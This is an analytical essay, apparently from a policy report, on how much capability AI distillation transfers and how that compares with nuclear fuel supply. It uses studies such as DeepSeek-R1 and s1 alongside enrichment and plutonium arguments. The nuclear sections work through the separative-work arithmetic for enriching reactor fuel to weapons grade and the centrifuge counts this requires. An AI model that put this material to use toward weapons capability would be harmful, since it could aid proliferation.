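A student model that learns only by imitation can at best match its teacher as it was when the answers were collected. When the supplier releases a better model, the student's owner has to collect new answers to keep up. Anthropic reports that it released a new Claude model while the Chinese company MiniMax was still distilling the old one, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This is consistent with MiniMax depending on its supplier, although a company that could manage alone would also prefer the better teacher.

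The faster the frontier moves, the sooner a student goes out of date. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) studied the log-perplexities that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The figures fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Measured skill has not sped up to match, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and researchers disagree about why. The frontier is therefore moving away from older students quickly, but probably not seven times as quickly as before.

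Simple arithmetic shows what happens when a supplier closes the account. Measure the student's lag $G$ in months of frontier progress:

$$G = d + (1 - r)\,t$$

Here $d$ is the number of months between collecting the answers and finishing the student, $t$ is the number of months since the account closed, and $r$ is the student's own rate of improvement as a fraction of the frontier's. Suppose the student takes four months to train, so $d=4$, and fully matches its teacher, which is a generous assumption. If it cannot improve by itself, then $r=0$, and two years after the account closed it is 28 months behind the frontier.

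The main objection is that $r$ is well above zero, because the owner can continue with reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn to solve science problems and write code during this later stage, which measures of pre-training miss entirely. A Chinese report on his article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the company's figures. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost identical pre-training results, but their scores on Anthropic's combined index of many benchmarks rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

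Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough value for $r$. He found that among open-weight reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well, benchmark scores still rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open-weight models (uncertainty range 35 to 75 percent). With $r=0.52$, the student in the example is about 16 months behind after two years, rather than 28 months behind. Across Ivanov's range, the lag runs from 10 months to just under 20.

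That may overstate how well a recipient would do after losing its supplier. Ivanov measured progress across many developers, some of whom may have been using new answers from closed models, and he is unsure whether his result applies to closed frontier models. Reinforcement learning also requires environments, which are automatically scored tasks on which a model trains. Anthropic runs thousands of them, according to 机器之心, and a recipient would have to build or buy its own.

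The argument from dependence still holds in a weaker form. As long as $r$ is below one, a recipient that loses access falls further behind every month, but its model still gets better, and the supplier can no longer slow or stop that improvement.

### Chips as a second barrier

If governments control the sale of advanced chips, or inspectors monitor large training runs, a country could have a perfect training set and still be unable to train on it at the necessary scale. Distillation at scale also needs advanced chips, so Anthropic argues that restricting them limits copying as well as ordinary training. Anthropic has long supported export controls on chips, and it does not say in its post how many chips a distiller would need.

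The copying step alone needs surprisingly few. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each weight and each token. For a student with 100 billion weights and the 10 billion tokens from the earlier example, the total is

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{10} = 6 \times 10^{21}$$

operations. Laws in California and New York treat $10^{26}$ operations as the mark of a frontier model, which is more than 16,000 times as much. Pre-training the base model, running millions of attempts in reinforcement learning, and serving the finished model to a whole country all take far more chips than the imitation does. Anthropic's point therefore holds for a complete programme of development and much less for a recipient that downloads a base model and fine-tunes it.

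The barrier for complete programmes is also lower than most people had assumed. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and some took much less. The models below that level included some that had advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he concluded a threshold of $10^{26}$ alone would miss some capable models. Anthropic has proposed $10^{25}$ instead. In the article that 机器之心 describes, Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, and thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above $10^{26}$.

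This is a serious problem for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) gives the example of Plan A, a proposal to make algorithmic advances public on the reasoning that inspectors would be watching every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier training fits on smaller clusters, the inspectors have many more places to watch. Vladimir Nesov replied that the strongest Claude models may have used more computing power, since the claim covers only "most" of them. He guesses that Claude Fable 5, released in June, took about $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, and that a model of the same strength would still need about $10^{26}$ with the improved methods now available. If so, a threshold might still catch the models that matter most, although his figures are estimates from outside the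 company.

Two things limit how much this helps a country that has only outputs. First, Anthropic can train cheaply because of its methods, and outputs reveal less about methods than about anything else. A country without those methods would pay something closer to the old, higher cost until it learned them from publications or departing staff, or developed them itself. AI may shorten that wait, since McCandlish expects it to do a growing share of the work on algorithms, and a customer could use a rented model for the same work.

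Second, a single training run is a small part of what development costs. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers also use it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that presumably pays for serving customers. But a country that could afford one frontier training run might still be unable to afford the experiments needed to design the next one, which is much of the difference between possession and development capability.

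### What falling prices change

The cost of running models is also falling. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a doctoral-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent. At those prices, the cost of a million answers of that quality would have fallen from $300,000 to $400.

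These are prices for using models and don't directly measure the cost of training one. As they fall, a distiller can buy teacher answers of a given quality cheaply in bulk. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running the student repeatedly, so more efficient models make it cheaper too. They also reduce the number of chips needed to serve a whole population. But part of the fall in prices may come from companies giving up the premium they charge when a skill is new. Roodman and Bye suggest this as a reason why prices drop by 66 percent a quarter at first and by only 32 percent a quarter two years later. A country running its own model on its own chips saves nothing when suppliers accept smaller profit margins.

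Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, sees the same figures as good news for the leading suppliers. Their models keep getting cheaper at every level of performance, so he thinks open models threaten them less than it appears. The same reasoning applies to a distilled student model. By the time it is ready, the supplier may be selling the same skill for less than the student costs to run. A recipient that wants only the economic benefit would then have little reason to distill, but one that fears losing access might still pay a lot for a model that nobody can switch off.

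### Old skills that remain dangerous

Being two years behind is a handicap in a commercial or military race, where the distance between competitors matters. Some dangers don't depend on that distance. A model that can help someone make a pathogen can still do so after a better model appears. Delay helps more in computer security, because defenders can use the newer model to find weaknesses and, if they follow through, repair them before the older model's skills spread.

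Chip controls offer little protection once a model with a given skill can run on ordinary hardware. Epoch AI's finding about consumer graphics cards suggests that this can happen within about a year of the skill first appearing in frontier models, and inspectors will not be able to monitor every gaming computer.

Sokhansanj takes the danger seriously but says nobody yet knows how much distillation adds to it. He wants the American government's AI testing centre to find out whether distillation materially improves dangerous abilities, whether it preserves or removes safeguards, and whether open-weight models already provide the same help. The last question matters a great deal today, because distilling a skill adds little danger if the skill is already free to download. It would matter less under an international monopoly that had stopped the release of new open models, because the laboratory's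 own service could become the main source of new skills. Members might accept a distilled model that trailed by two years if they mainly feared a rival, but if they feared a particular weapon, they would have to keep the relevant skill out of the service from the start.

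## The case that enriched uranium is not free of capability either

Reactor fuel gives its buyer more than electricity, though both sides of the argument about AI outputs tend to overlook this. A sample of enriched uranium carries traces of how it was made. Most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb has already been done in low-enriched uranium (LEU), and a reactor makes plutonium as it runs. Some countries have also bought whole enrichment plants, which is more like receiving an AI model than receiving its outputs.

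### What a sample reveals

Investigators who seize smuggled uranium use nuclear forensics to find out where it came from. Measuring the share of uranium-235 gives the enrichment level directly. They infer the rest of its history from isotopes present in tiny amounts. Natural uranium contains 50 to 60 parts per million of uranium-234, and according to Barzashka and Oelrich's *Separation Theory*, that amount varies slightly from mine to mine, which can help identify the source. Uranium-236 forms inside reactors, so finding it shows that some of the uranium fed into the enrichment process had already been in a reactor.

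The same isotopes may also show what kind of plant did the enriching. Wood (2008), in *Effects of Separation Processes on Minor Uranium Isotopes in Enrichment Cascades*, compared centrifuges with gaseous diffusion, the porous-barrier method that EURODIF used. Diffusion separates isotopes according to the ratio of their molecular weights, and a centrifuge according to the difference. For each isotope $i$, a separation factor $\alpha_i$ measures how strongly one stage enriches it relative to uranium-238. In a centrifuge, to a good approximation,

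$$\alpha_i - 1 = \frac{\Delta M_i}{3}\,(\alpha_{235} - 1)$$

where $\Delta M_i$ is the number of mass units by which the isotope is lighter than uranium-238. Uranium-234 is four units lighter, so it gains four thirds as much as uranium-235. Wood's model predicts that 5 percent fuel made from natural uranium contains about 4 percent less uranium-234 if it came from centrifuges than if it came from diffusion. For uranium recovered from spent fuel and enriched to 75 percent, centrifuges leave about 18 percent more uranium-236. These are calculations, and Wood wanted measurements from real plants to check them.

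A centrifuge builder would learn almost nothing from this. Wood's model represents the whole machine as a single number, $\alpha_{235}$, which depends on the rotor's speed and length, the temperature and the gas flow. Many different designs could produce the same value. A sample might therefore reveal one fact about the machine, much as Carlini and colleagues learned the width of a commercial language model from its answers, but nobody could build a rotor from that fact.

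### How much of a bomb's enrichment is already in the fuel

LEU passes on something more useful to a weapons programme than clues, namely finished work. The separative work unit (SWU) measures how much sorting of isotopes a plant has done, whatever machines it uses. It rests on a value function, an idea that Barzashka and Oelrich trace to the physicist Paul Dirac in 1941. The function gives each kilogram of uranium a value that depends only on its fraction $x$ of uranium-235:

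$$V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

A plant turns $F$ kilograms of feed into $P$ kilograms of product and $W$ kilograms of depleted leftovers, called tails. The separative work is the value that comes out minus the value that went in:

$$S = P\,V(x_p) + W\,V(x_t) - F\,V(x_f)$$

No uranium is lost during enrichment, so the three concentrations also determine the quantities: $F/P = (x_p - x_t)/(x_f - x_t)$, and $W = F - P$.

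Suppose a state wants 1 kg of 90 percent uranium, starts from natural uranium at 0.711 percent, and leaves 0.3 percent in the tails. It needs 218.25 kg of feed, and the work is

$$S = 1.758 + 217.25 \times 5.771 - 218.25 \times 4.869 \approx 193 \text{ SWU}$$

If the state starts from reactor fuel enriched to 4.5 percent, it needs only 21.4 kg of feed and about 60 SWU. The fuel supplier has already done the other 133 SWU, or about 69 percent of the work, because each kilogram of that fuel took 6.23 SWU to make. The physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, gets 71 percent for slightly richer fuel and a slightly richer product.

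Enrichment consists of removing uranium-238. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of it for every atom of uranium-235, and 4.5 percent fuel has about 21. Most of the unwanted atoms are therefore already gone, even though 4.5 percent is much closer to 0.7 than to 90.

A state with plenty of fuel can save still more work by using it wastefully. The last column below gives the work needed to produce 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent, which contains the 25 kg of uranium-235 that the IAEA counts as a "significant quantity".

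| Feed | Uranium-235 left in tails | Feed per kg of product | SWU per kg of product | SWU for a significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.3% | 218 kg | 193 | 5,360 |
| 4.5% fuel | 0.3% | 21.4 kg | 60 | 1,660 |
| 4.5% fuel | 1.2% | 26.9 kg | 38 | 1,070 |

Gilinsky, Miller and Hubbard (2004) warn in *A Fresh Examination of the Proliferation Dangers of Light Water Reactors* that LEU can cut the size of a secret enrichment plant by a factor of five, which matches the bottom row. Iran's oldest centrifuges each produced at most about 1 SWU a year, so the last column is also roughly the number of them that would have to run for a year, and a thousand machines are much easier to hide than five thousand.

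More highly enriched fuel gives a bigger head start. By the same calculation, 90 percent of the enrichment work is already done at 19.75 percent, just within the legal definition of LEU. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that today's commercial fuel cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. But some new reactor designs use fuel enriched to 10 to 20 percent, and a country with such fuel could be only days from a bomb, according to an analysis the group describes. Holdren thinks a weapon made directly from 20 percent uranium is hardly practical because it would need so much material.

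A state without centrifuges cannot do even the last 60 SWU of enrichment, so fuel helps only states that already have them, much as AI outputs help those that already have chips and engineers. But each additional kilogram of highly enriched uranium requires another 21.4 kg of fuel and another 60 SWU, whereas a student model can apply what it has learned to the next task without any more answers from the model that taught it.

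### Plutonium and the limits of inspection

A reactor makes weapons material while it generates electricity. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239 over the following days. Part of this plutonium fissions and adds to the reactor's output, and the rest stays in the spent fuel. Separating it from the uranium and the intensely radioactive waste requires a reprocessing plant.

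How reassuring that is depends on how hard a reprocessing plant is to build and hide. Gilinsky and colleagues thought a small secret plant was well within the abilities of a country like Iran or North Korea. They worried especially about fuel that a government removes early, because its plutonium is close to weapons grade. They estimated that a reactor the size of Iran's would contain up to 60 Nagasaki bombs' worth of this plutonium about a year after starting up. Holdren, writing in 2026, considers reprocessing more demanding, more dangerous and harder to conceal than enrichment, and notes that Iran has no reprocessing plant.

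Plutonium is a closer parallel to saved AI answers than fresh fuel is, because it accumulates through honest use. A power station in normal operation produces spent fuel that contains plutonium, and a hospital that uses an AI service for five years will have an archive of answers whether or not it meant to train on them. A nuclear supplier can take the spent fuel back, as Russia does with the fuel it supplies for Iran's Bushehr reactor. An AI supplier can ask a customer to delete its archive, but it cannot collect every copy.

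Where fuel stays in the country, inspectors compare the records with the fresh and spent fuel on site, and cameras record the stores between visits. These checks can warn other governments that a country is seizing its own fuel, but they can't physically prevent it. The warning helps only if it comes before the country has a bomb and other governments act on it. In 2004 the IAEA reviewed its camera tapes in Iran once every 90 days, which Gilinsky and colleagues said was long enough for Iran to make a first weapon. They wanted live surveillance and stricter accounting for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors had also missed the secret enrichment programmes in Iraq, North Korea and Libya.

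Inspectors need to both count fuel and search for secret plants. Missing fuel is much more alarming if the country may have a hidden cascade, and starting from LEU lets the country use a smaller one. Even so, inspectors know how much fuel they are looking for. Holdren's figures imply that a large reactor's yearly load of 20 tonnes could yield about one tonne of 93 percent uranium. Even at the low end of his estimate of their capacity, Iran's centrifuges before the June 2025 strikes could in theory have done that conversion in a year. Starting from natural uranium, they would have produced about 300 kg. These amounts are alarming, but an inspector can calculate them before the fuel is delivered.

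### Selling the plant without the design

Enrichment plants are a harder test because the buyer gets the machines. In the American and European arrangements, the seller is the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which Urenco owned jointly with the French firm Areva. Areva bought ETC's centrifuges to replace its old diffusion plant. A 2005 report in the trade journal NuclearFuel, reposted by the French campaign group Sortir du nucléaire, described the planned plant as a "black box" in which Areva would have no access to individual components or design information.

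A treaty among Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands, published by the UK Government as *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007), governs the arrangement. It entitles Urenco and Areva to as many centrifuges as they certify they need, but owning part of ETC gives a shareholder no right to classified information. Although France has nuclear weapons, the French plants must remain under IAEA safeguards and may not make weapons-grade uranium for bombs. All four governments must agree before any of the technology leaves their territories.

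The treaty also limits the buyer's own research. None of the four governments may support commercial centrifuge research outside ETC unless it has first offered the project to ETC and ETC has declined. Sealing the machines would achieve less if the buyer could run a rival programme with engineers who had spent years operating them.

Even here the controls have gaps, which Hibbs and Rengifo call "gray" areas. A few American regulators received classified design information because they had to confirm that Urenco's plant in New Mexico was safe. Some of the people assembling the centrifuges received it too. Hibbs and Rengifo think the controls are fairly robust. But France and the United States are easy cases, because both already had nuclear weapons and enrichment plants of their own and didn't need to open a centrifuge to get a bomb.

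China was a harder case, and Russia, its supplier, hid less of the technology. Under agreements that began in 1992, Russia supplied centrifuges and trained Chinese workers to run them. *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex* (Bukharin, 2004) reports that shrouds covered some sensitive equipment but not the centrifuges. A confidentiality agreement protected the designs, and Russia sold China an older generation of centrifuge while planning to install models at home with 1.5 to 2 times the capacity. One Russian participant said, "We are doing this at our own peril; but the money is good."

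As the Russian machines arrived, China's state nuclear company began to adapt the technology and design its own centrifuges. It opened a demonstration plant using them in 2010 and announced complete independence in enrichment technology in 2013. Zhang (2015) judges in *China's Uranium Enrichment Complex* that the Chinese design is likely based on the Russian one. Russia's four deliveries provided a capacity of 1.5 million SWU a year. By late 2023, China's total capacity was about 11 million SWU a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *China started operation of two new enrichment plants in 2023* (2023).

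China's own research may deserve some of the credit. Zhang dates the country's centrifuge research to 1958, and Arms Control Wonk's *China's New Centrifuge Plants* (2013) describes a machine that Chinese engineers built in 1981 using information published abroad. A pilot plant followed in the mid-1980s but worked poorly, so China turned to Russia. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *China adds new enrichment facility at the Hanzhong plant* (2018) also reports the company's claim that its newer centrifuges are independent designs. We can't know how China would have progressed without the Russian sale in the 1990s, so the sale's contribution is as hard to measure as distillation's contribution to a Chinese AI model. Still, after struggling with centrifuges for decades, China was mass-producing them within about fifteen years of starting to run Russia's.

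A country can evidently own an enrichment plant without having its design, but keeping the design from the owner requires sealed machines, a supplier that stays involved, and limits on the owner's own research. If the owner can inspect the machines and has experienced engineers, the supplier's main protection is to have better technology at home. An international laboratory that placed encrypted weights in its members' data centres would be in much the same position as the supplier.

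### Whether the nuclear comparison is worth making

Some critics reject the whole comparison. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes the familiar point that AI is a general-purpose technology, but its stronger objection is that AI has no input that governments can withhold as they withhold enriched uranium and plutonium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved advanced ones into China, the few companies that dominate the supply chain may soon lose their dominance, and better algorithms let developers use fewer chips.

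The critics are right that people can copy text and models without limit, but they oversimplify the nuclear side. Centrifuge designs are also information, and they spread from Urenco to Pakistan and onwards because an insider stole them. The nuclear trade has always had secret information that people could copy, but it has been able to sell fuel widely because the fuel does not contain that information.

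They also argue that even the crudest nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. This seems correct for most uses, but it is an odd argument against sharing AI on the nuclear model. If an old model confers little strategic advantage, a member state that distils one gains less from the laboratory than a state that builds one crude bomb gains from the non-proliferation system. The exception is a skill such as designing a pathogen, for which an old model may be good enough.

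Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, defend the comparison, but mainly as a guide to institutions. They accept that the technologies differ, but reply that computing is a physical process that needs buildings, energy and chips, which somebody can guard and inspect. They most want to copy the IAEA's structure, a secretariat with some independence from governments and enough technical expertise to audit both public and private sites. They give the example of 2003, when the agency's head contradicted the United States over weapons in Iraq.

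That is a good answer to people who say AI is too ephemeral to inspect, but it does little to solve the problem of outputs. A data centre is large and uses a great deal of power, whereas ten billion tokens of saved answers take up roughly 40 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick. Baker (2023), one of the works Hatz reviews, argues much as Backovsky and Bryson do that checking an AI treaty might become no harder than checking a nuclear one if inspectors concentrate on chips. Ding (2024), which Hatz also reviews, is more relevant to shared technology. Ding found that countries need a lot of trust to cooperate on complex nuclear safety systems, because helping the other side properly can mean exposing sensitive information. The American regulators' need to see inside the black box is a small example of the same difficulty.

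### What remains of the contrast

Reactor fuel gives its buyer more than electricity. A state with centrifuges also gets more than two thirds of the enrichment work for a bomb, and any state with a reactor gets plutonium. But nobody can copy a kilogram of low-enriched uranium (LEU), so a buyer that diverts its fuel to a weapon has to give up the electricity or find more fuel. The buyer also can't learn how to build a centrifuge rotor from LEU, because its forensic traces contain far too little information.

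Inspectors can also calculate the separative work that went into enriched uranium. The same equations let them check whether the feed, product and tails at a declared plant add up, and calculate the most that a missing shipment could contribute to a bomb. But no formula converts ten billion tokens of saved answers into a quantity of skill, because how much a customer's model gains from them depends on which questions the customer asked, what the model could already do, and how the customer trained it on the answers.

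## How much capability passes through outputs in experiments

Researchers can measure how much skill outputs pass on, but only one case at a time. They test a student model, train it on a teacher's outputs, and test it again. Where all three scores exist, the share of the gap that training closed is

$$g = \frac{\text{student after} - \text{student before}}{\text{teacher} - \text{student before}}$$

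A $g$ of 1 means the student matched its teacher on that test, and a negative $g$ means the training made the student worse at it. The same student can have a high $g$ on one test and a negative $g$ on another.

### Early students copied style better than knowledge

In early 2023, several groups announced that small open models trained on ChatGPT's answers nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70 percent of these models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

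But the students did not improve on tests with right answers, including tests of coding and general knowledge. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-weight LLaMA model's score fell from 20 to 15 after training, while ChatGPT scored 31. The students had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model did so 13 percent of the time and the most heavily trained one 81 percent. The raters, who were not experts, often mistook confident, well-organised answers for correct ones.

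A second experiment in the same paper has held up better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions and trained the same LLaMA model on them. It scored 27, closing 64 percent of the gap. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitating one skill is far more feasible than imitating a whole model, and that a better base model helps more than additional imitation data.

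Since then, open base models have become much stronger, and teacher models have begun to produce long reasoning traces before they answer. Most later studies target a particular kind of skill, usually mathematics, programming or using websites.

### What reasoning traces pass on

The best-known of these studies, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a reasoning model with 671 billion weights that learned largely through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used it to generate 800,000 samples, then trained six smaller open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, on those samples. DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen base model through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning with no teacher.

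| Model | AIME 2024 (contest maths) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

On AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, the distilled 32-billion-weight model scored within about seven points of a teacher some twenty times its size, while the model trained without the teacher was nearly 33 points behind. The distilled model benefited from all the reinforcement learning DeepSeek had already done on the large model. In this respect a reasoning trace resembles low-enriched uranium, since the recipient of either benefits from work already done. Narrow tests can mislead, though.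 The smallest distilled model easily beat GPT-4o at contest maths but did much worse than it at science and programming.

DeepSeek owned the teacher model, so it could read every reasoning trace in full and ask as many questions as it liked, and nobody could cut off its access. But the students trained only on the teacher's text, not on its output probabilities, so a customer who could see full traces could have used the same method.

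Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, were in roughly that position. They collected reasoning traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking through its API and trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on just 1,000 of them. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The student's AIME score rose from 26.7 to 50.0 percent, against 60.0 for its teacher, so $g$ was 0.70. The researchers then raised the score to 56.7 percent by inserting the word "Wait" whenever the student was about to stop, which made it think for longer. The test has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points and small differences mean little.

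The figure of 1,000 examples understates the leak, because the researchers first sent Gemini about 59,000 questions, all of which the supplier would have seen. They then chose 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety, partly by the length of Gemini's reasoning. Training on a random 1,000 from the same pool gave a score of only 36.7 percent. A student model trained on the whole pool solved just one more AIME problem than one trained on the chosen 1,000, and its training used more than fifty times as much chip time. The automatic grader judged only 53.6 percent of the chosen solutions correct. The researchers kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning, and the student still improved.

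### Answers, summaries and full reasoning

OpenAI's first reasoning models, the o1 series, hid their reasoning and showed customers a summary. Huang, Zou and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University still managed to distill them in *O1 Replication Journey* (2024). According to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), the team prompted o1-mini to expand its summaries into something like the missing reasoning. After training on tens of thousands of these samples, a 72-billion-weight Qwen maths model solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems, while OpenAI's o1-preview solved 12 and o1-mini solved 21. The comparison doesn't include the Qwen model's score before distillation, so it isn't enough to calculate $g$, but the outputs were clearly still useful for training with the reasoning hidden.

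Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) compared kinds of output more directly in *The Distillation Game*. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on material from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The model scored 3.4 percent when it was trained on questions and bare answers. Adding the commercial models' displayed reasoning, which was only a summary, raised the score to between 52 and 55 percent. The gain on harder maths problems was much smaller.

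The 3.4 percent is partly due to the format. A student that trains on answers alone learns to answer immediately, and a small model cannot do several steps of arithmetic without writing them down. Another of their experiments allows a more interesting comparison, between summaries and full traces. The same Llama model reached about 58 percent after training on the full traces of an open model with 7 billion weights. The teachers were different, so the two results don't isolate the effect of summarising, but they make it unlikely that a summary removes most of what a small student can use on easy problems.

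Full traces can even be worse than short ones for training a student. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) found that longer reasoning chains noticeably lowered students' performance. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), the researchers trained a model with 8 billion weights on 37 traces from a stronger teacher and varied how much reasoning they kept. Out of 18 hard tasks, the student solved one when trained with no reasoning, eight with up to 1,500 characters, and three with up to 3,000. According to the paper, the best length depends on how long the student, rather than the teacher, can stay coherent. A supplier that shortens its model's reasoning to protect it might therefore make the traces better training data for some small students.

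### Agent skills and unfamiliar tasks

In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) distilled the ability to carry out tasks on websites. Google's Gemini 3 Pro generated 3,000 tasks on six sites, including an online shop, a forum and a code repository, and attempted them. Another copy of Gemini judged the attempts. Records of the 2,322 attempts judged successful, averaging seven steps each, became training data for a Qwen model with 9 billion weights.

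The researchers then tested the student on new tasks on the same six sites (WebArena) and on a business platform that was not in its training (WorkArena). Tasks at the harder level of WorkArena combine many operations.

| Source | Test | Before | After | Teacher | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gudibande and colleagues, broad data | Factual questions | 20 | 15 | 31 | Student got worse |
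| Gudibande and colleagues, narrow data | Factual questions | 20 | 27 | 31 | 64% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Contest maths | 26.7 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 70% |
| Lù and Reddy | Familiar websites | 31.0 | 41.5 | 51.2 | 52% |
| Lù and Reddy | New platform, basic tasks | 33.3 | 51.5 | 79.7 | 39% |
| Lù and Reddy | New platform, long tasks | 2.2 | 9.7 | 41.6 | 19% |

The student improved by 18 points on a platform it had never seen, so it learned something general. But it closed less of the gap there than on familiar sites, and it closed the least on long tasks. An undistilled Qwen model three times its size matched it on the familiar sites and scored nearly twice as high on the long tasks. Lù and Reddy suggest that long tasks benefit from a larger model, which a couple of thousand records can't replace.

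When they removed the reasoning from the training records and left the actions, the student scored only 33.6 percent, less than three points above its starting score. The actions alone taught this student little at this scale, which weakens the worry that a customer can learn an agent's skill by logging what it does on the customer's own computers. Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper teacher, produced more recorded steps than Gemini 3 Pro, but its student was much weaker, so the volume of outputs is a poor guide to how much capability has leaked.

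Other students have also done worse away from their training tasks. On 44 tasks of kinds it had not trained on, the student in *Interaction Scaling* succeeded about half as often as its teacher. In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues took about 5,000 of their o1 answers to maths problems, added Chinese translations, and trained a general 72-billion-weight Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples. The model's scores on two tests of general conversation rose, from 81.6 to 88.0 and from 77.2 to 87.2. Its score on one test of Chinese factual knowledge fell from 69.1 to 62.7, and its scores on two other factual tests barely changed or fell slightly. Training on maths therefore improved the model's conversation but slightly weakened its factual knowledge, which is close to what happened to the students of 2023.

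*On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) recommends measuring separately whether a student model fails to pick up its teacher's advantage and whether it loses abilities it already had. The second problem is easy to miss. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a student can keep its teacher's headline score while losing less visible abilities, such as a sense of when it is likely to be wrong. A country that tested its distilled model only on the copied skills could overestimate the model's overall capability.

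### When distillation beats ordinary training

All these experiments start from a base model that somebody else has trained. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, asked how far a teacher can help with pre-training itself. They trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula for the student's cross-entropy $L_S$, its average error in predicting text:

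$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S\,d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here $L_T$ is the teacher's error, $N_S$ is the number of weights in the student, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trains on. $\tilde{L}_S$ is the error the same student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The remaining symbols are positive constants fitted to the experiments.

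The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer, and with unlimited size and data the student matches its teacher. The teacher's size matters only through $L_T$. A better teacher lowers the first term but raises the middle factor, because a weak student has more trouble imitating a very good teacher. Past some point, a better teacher therefore produces a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap. A small country training a small model might get a better student from last year's teacher than from this year's.

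Given enough data and computing power, ordinary training always matches distillation. Distillation is more efficient only if the amount of student training stays below a threshold that rises with the student's size, and if the teacher already exists or has other uses. For someone who has no teacher and wants only one student, training the student directly is more efficient.

A member of an international laboratory would meet the second condition automatically, because the laboratory would have built the teacher for its own purposes. The laboratory's chips would also do much of the computation. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, and training one takes about six. If the teacher is ten times the student's size, the laboratory performs about 20 operations for every 6 the member performs. Distillation therefore helps most where chips are scarce, and chip controls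 are meant to create that scarcity.

The benefit of distillation varies a good deal between model families. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) compared distilled students with models of the same size trained without a teacher. Distillation closed about 17 percent of the gap in prediction error between the teacher and the model trained without one in Pythia, 81 percent in Qwen-3 and 88 percent in OLMo-2.

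These results apply only loosely to commercial services. Busbridge and colleagues gave their students the teacher's full probabilities for every token, which customers rarely get, and they measured prediction error, which is only a rough guide to skill. Their largest student was also far smaller than a frontier model.

### Whether a student can pass its teacher

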